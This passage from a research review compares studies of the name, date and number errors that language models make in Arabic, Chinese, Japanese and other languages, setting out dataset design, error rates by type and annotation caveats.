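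Value errors no longer stood out when the models summarized a text. Six models made more name errors than value errors, five made more value errors, and GPT-4o made equally few of both. With only 100 summaries, one error changes a rate by a percentage point, so most of these differences mean little. The most common faults in the summaries were fabrications and departures from the article's content.

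The count of wrong names may also be too low. When asked who Britain's first prime minister was, a model answered "Lord Robert Peel". This answer is labelled a factual contradiction in the annotation example, although the mistake is a name. Factual contradictions were the most common type of error overall, and an unknown number of them may be wrong names or dates.

Alansari and Luqman also tested five models on Arabic and English versions of the same questions about popular misconceptions. All five did somewhat worse in Arabic. GPT-4o was wrong 44.8% of the time in Arabic and 42.5% in English, and OpenAI's o3 was wrong 64.9% in Arabic and 54.8% in English. This comparison keeps the subject matter constant, but it counts wrong answers without sorting them by type.

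### Arabic questions chosen to cause errors

*Evaluating and Detecting LLMs Hallucination in Arabic Question Answering* reports that the 300 answers contained recurring errors in names and numbers, which prompted the researchers to build a harder test. For that test, described in *HalluScore* (2026), Alansari and Luqman told question writers to focus on names, numbers, rare facts, common false beliefs and questions with no answer. They tried 1,153 questions on 17 models, kept the 327 that at least three models got wrong, and then wrote 500 more that targeted the weaknesses they had seen.

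A high error rate for names and numbers in this set would therefore partly reflect the instructions. The choice of questions also raised the overall rate. Fanar gave a false main answer to 79.3% of the questions, although only 44.7% of its answers in HalluTruthQA-4K contained an error of any kind. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 25.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4 with 33.0%. On questions about Arab culture, their rates were higher, at 33.4% and 45.5%.

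Ordinary factual questions caused fewer errors than questions with confusing wording or false premises. One question, for example, was what year the singer Mohammed Abdu performed with Umm Kulthum, although the two never sang together. A model that answers with a year makes a date error only because it accepted the premise. Models showed the same weakness in English tests of invented things and impossible requests.

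The researchers also recorded partial hallucinations, in which the main answer is right but an added detail is wrong. The wrong details were most often names and numbers. This supports the common view that mostly right answers contain wrong details, but such answers were rare. The paper's table gives rates from 0.00% to 0.04%, but one answer out of 827 is already 0.12%, so these are presumably fractions, which would make the true range about 0% to 4%.

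Prompting for short answers without extra details helped keep these rates low. Claude Opus 4 still averaged 25 words per answer and had a partial hallucination rate of about 3%, while GPT-5 averaged eight words and had a rate of about 1%. Prompting for a biography would give both models many more chances to add a false date.

### Chinese questions sorted by expected error

To test models in Chinese, *C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a Qwen model to write questions, correct answers and plausible false answers from 1,399 pages of online encyclopedias. The Qwen model then labelled each question by the type of error in its false answers, so the labels describe the error a question was designed to cause, which may differ from the error a model makes. GPT-4o judged whether the answers of 16 models conflicted with the correct ones.

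| Model | Names and other entities | Times and places | Invented facts | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 35.7% | 22.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 39.0% | 24.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.4% | 45.9% | 33.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.0% | 65.4% | 53.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.4% | 80.1% | 65.3% | 50.2% |

(The paper has two more types, relations and references, but their percentages fit only about 30 questions each.)

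All 16 models did worse on questions about entities, and on those about times and places, than on questions about attributes, such as what something does, what it is made of or what it looks like. For GPT-4o, the error rate was more than twice as high. The English FactNet probe has no attribute questions to compare with those about dates and names.

However, Zhang and colleagues note that questions about entities, times and places have a single correct answer, so any other answer counts as an error. There are many correct ways to describe what a pen is for, and a vague description may not conflict with the reference answer. Some of the gap could therefore come from how precise an answer has to be. Zhang and colleagues also think that models confuse similar entities and misremember times and places, but the error rates can't separate these explanations.

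The category for times and places also combines two kinds of detail that models may get wrong at quite different rates. In the FactNet probe, GPT-4o was wrong far more often on dates than on places. If the same were true in Chinese, the rate for dates alone would be higher than the combined rate in the table. Quantities have no category of their own, so the Chinese results don't show whether models often get numbers other than dates wrong.

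Zhang and colleagues discarded questions that failed an automatic check or whose result was uncertain. People then judged the type labels correct in 94.3% of a sample that had passed, compared with 76.0% of an unchecked sample. The labels are probably accurate enough to support the large difference between entities and attributes, but not small differences between neighbouring types.

### Japanese errors compared with newspaper corrections

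Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, compared model errors with journalists' mistakes. They sorted 234 published corrections from the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* into 11 categories. They applied the same categories to 245 false model answers from JTruthfulQA, a Japanese set of questions and answers, and to 375 false numerical answers from HaluEval, an English dataset.

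In the Japanese answers, models often replaced a name with another of the same kind, such as one former prime minister with another. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o in English. Iwamoto and colleagues don't give counts by category for the model answers, so their paper doesn't show how frequent these replacements were in Japanese.

Three kinds of human error made up 21% of the corrections but appeared in only one of the 620 model answers. These were 23 names or words written with the wrong characters for the right sound, 15 numbers of the wrong size, such as 2 tons for 20,000 tons, and 11 wrong units or periods.

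The wrong characters come from the way people type Japanese. They type a word by its sound and choose its characters from a list, so they can easily confuse 本多 and 本田, which are both read "Honda". A language model doesn't use such a list. Most of the wrong numbers in HaluEval had as many digits as the correct ones, which makes them look plausible. But people had models produce those errors on purpose, and HaluEval is in English, so the result for numbers is weak evidence about natural errors in Japanese. Translation systems do sometimes get the size of numbers wrong.

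### Marked errors in 14 languages

Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (*SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025) collected naturally occurring errors in 14 languages for a competition called Mu-SHROOM. For each language, they wrote questions about 100 or 200 Wikipedia pages, generated several answers to each question with open models, and picked one, favouring answers that seemed to contain a hallucination. At least three people marked the errors in each chosen answer by highlighting the fewest characters that would need to change.

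The questions ask for closed answers such as numbers, places and names, so errors in those details are bound to be common. The annotators marked where an error was but didn't label its type. The hand-picked answers also can't show how often the models were wrong. For that reason, the researchers checked separate random samples of 100 answers in nine languages and counted mistakes in fluency and in facts. The table shows these counts, along with the annotators' agreement on the main test data:

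| Language | Fluency mistakes | Factual mistakes | Agreement on spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 3 | 70 | 0.87 |
| French | 1 | 57 | 0.81 |
| Catalan | 18 | 79 | 0.80 |
| Finnish | 16 | 87 | 0.79 |
| Arabic | 7 | 97 | 0.76 |
| Basque | 68 | 46 | 0.74 |
| Czech | 24 | 82 | 0.71 |
| Chinese | 11 | 96 | 0.58 |
| Spanish | 1 | 66 | 0.51 |

Basque was the only language with more fluency mistakes than factual ones. The models wrote many badly formed sentences in Basque but few in Spanish. The low number of factual mistakes in Basque doesn't mean that the models were more accurate in it, because the questions varied by language and some garbled answers may not have contained a clear claim to check.

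Agreement is the share of all marked text that the average annotator marked. If one person marks "1893" and another marks "in 1893", they agree on the error but score only 0.79, because one marked four of the seven characters and the other marked all seven. English had the lowest agreement, 0.49. English, Spanish and Chinese had more annotators than the other languages, which lowers the score, but this didn't explain all of the difference. Disagreement about where an error begins and ends is evidently not specific to small languages.

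In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) automatically built PsiloQA, a much larger dataset of about 70,000 answers in the same 14 languages. GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia passages, 24 models answered them without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o then marked the errors that occurred naturally in their answers.

Most PsiloQA spans have fewer than five words, while the median in HalluTruthQA-4K is six. This difference doesn't show that Arabic errors are longer, because the two datasets were annotated differently. In PsiloQA, GPT-4o was instructed to mark individual words rather than whole answers, while the Arabic experts marked enough text to make each error clear. Word counts are also a poor way to compare languages, because Arabic joins "and" and "the" to the next word and Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

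Three people checked GPT-4o's labels on 100 of the English answers. The overlap between their marks and GPT-4o's was 71.0%, not far below the average overlap between two people (76.8%). Nobody did this check for the other 13 languages, where GPT-4o may be less reliable, so differences between languages in PsiloQA could reflect how well GPT-4o marks errors as well as how well the models answer. Like the Mu-SHROOM spans, the PsiloQA spans have no labels for names, dates or numbers.

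### Scripts, digits and calendars

Many languages have several correct ways to write the same name, date or number, so a program that compares characters can wrongly treat equivalent forms as different. Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, so one Arabic name can become Muhammad, Mohammed or Mohamed in Latin letters. The number 77 may also appear as ٧٧ in Arabic text. Bekhouche and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having people compare meanings and accept different transliterations.

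Translation can also hide a real error. The Japanese surnames 本多 and 本田 both become "Honda" in English, and the Chinese surnames 李 and 黎 both become "Li" in the usual spelling without tone marks. Shafayat and colleagues translated model answers into English before checking them, which could make a wrong Chinese surname look correct.

Some researchers count a correct name in the wrong script as a hallucination. In *AraHalluEval*, a model correctly named the capital of Mozambique but wrote "Maputo" in Latin letters in an Arabic sentence. Alansari and Luqman class this as a faithfulness error, because the prompt asked for an answer in Arabic. Such switches occurred in 7.3% of GPT-4o's answers, more often than wrong names (4.0%) or wrong values (6.7%). A reader who saw only the total hallucination rate might overestimate how many factual mistakes GPT-4o made in Arabic.

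Dates can differ by calendar. The Islamic, or Hijri, calendar has a year of 354 or 355 days, so its years don't line up with Gregorian ones. The Hijri year 1400 ran from November 1979 to November 1980. The seizure of the Grand Mosque in Mecca began on the first day of that year, so 1400 and 1979 are both correct years for the event. Bekhouche and colleagues accepted equivalent dates in either calendar.

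Converting between calendars can also cause real errors. A model that remembers only that the seizure was in 1400 might give the Gregorian year as 1980, since most of 1400 fell in that year. A label such as "date error" wouldn't distinguish this from a wrongly remembered year. Models can also misunderstand how a calendar works. One *HalluScore* question asks whether a fast on the 10th of the month of Muharram is valid if that day coincides with Eid. It can't, because the Eid festivals fall in other months, but some models answered as if it could.

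### Languages without typed natural errors

Some multilingual datasets label errors by type but contain no natural errors. mFAVA, the test set ul Islam and colleagues built for their 30-language study, has 5,777 labelled spans. GPT-4 inserted those errors, so the number of each type doesn't show how often models make that error naturally. The researchers also considered their detector too weak at telling the types apart to estimate a rate for each. The Arabic and Turkish errors in HalluVerse25 were also inserted, so they can't show natural frequencies.

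The datasets with natural errors differ in what people or models labelled:

| Languages | Dataset | Who judged the errors | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | HalluTruthQA-4K | People | 22 narrow types, including entities, dates and numbers |
| Arabic | AraHalluEval | People | 12 measures across two tasks, including names and values |
| Chinese | C-FAITH | GPT-4o | Six types, assigned to the questions |
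| Japanese | Iwamoto and colleagues' sample | People | 11 categories, without full counts |
| Basque, Catalan, Farsi, Finnish, Hindi and nine others | Mu-SHROOM | People | None on the marked spans |
| The same 14 | PsiloQA | GPT-4o | None |

Arabic is the only language in the table that has natural errors sorted by type and might count as low-resource. Alansari and Luqman call it low-resource, while ul Islam and colleagues call it high-resource. Basque errors are divided only into errors of fluency and errors of fact. The published results for Swahili, Bengali and Icelandic are overall rates, which don't show whether dates go wrong more often than names.

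Researchers could label the human-marked spans in Basque, Catalan and Farsi by type, but Mu-SHROOM has only about 100 answers in each of these languages. If 30 of the answers contained a date and half of those dates were wrong, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. The error rates would also be too high because the answers were hand-picked. A better test would take a random sample of answers to the same questions in several languages and label every name, date and number, including the correct ones.
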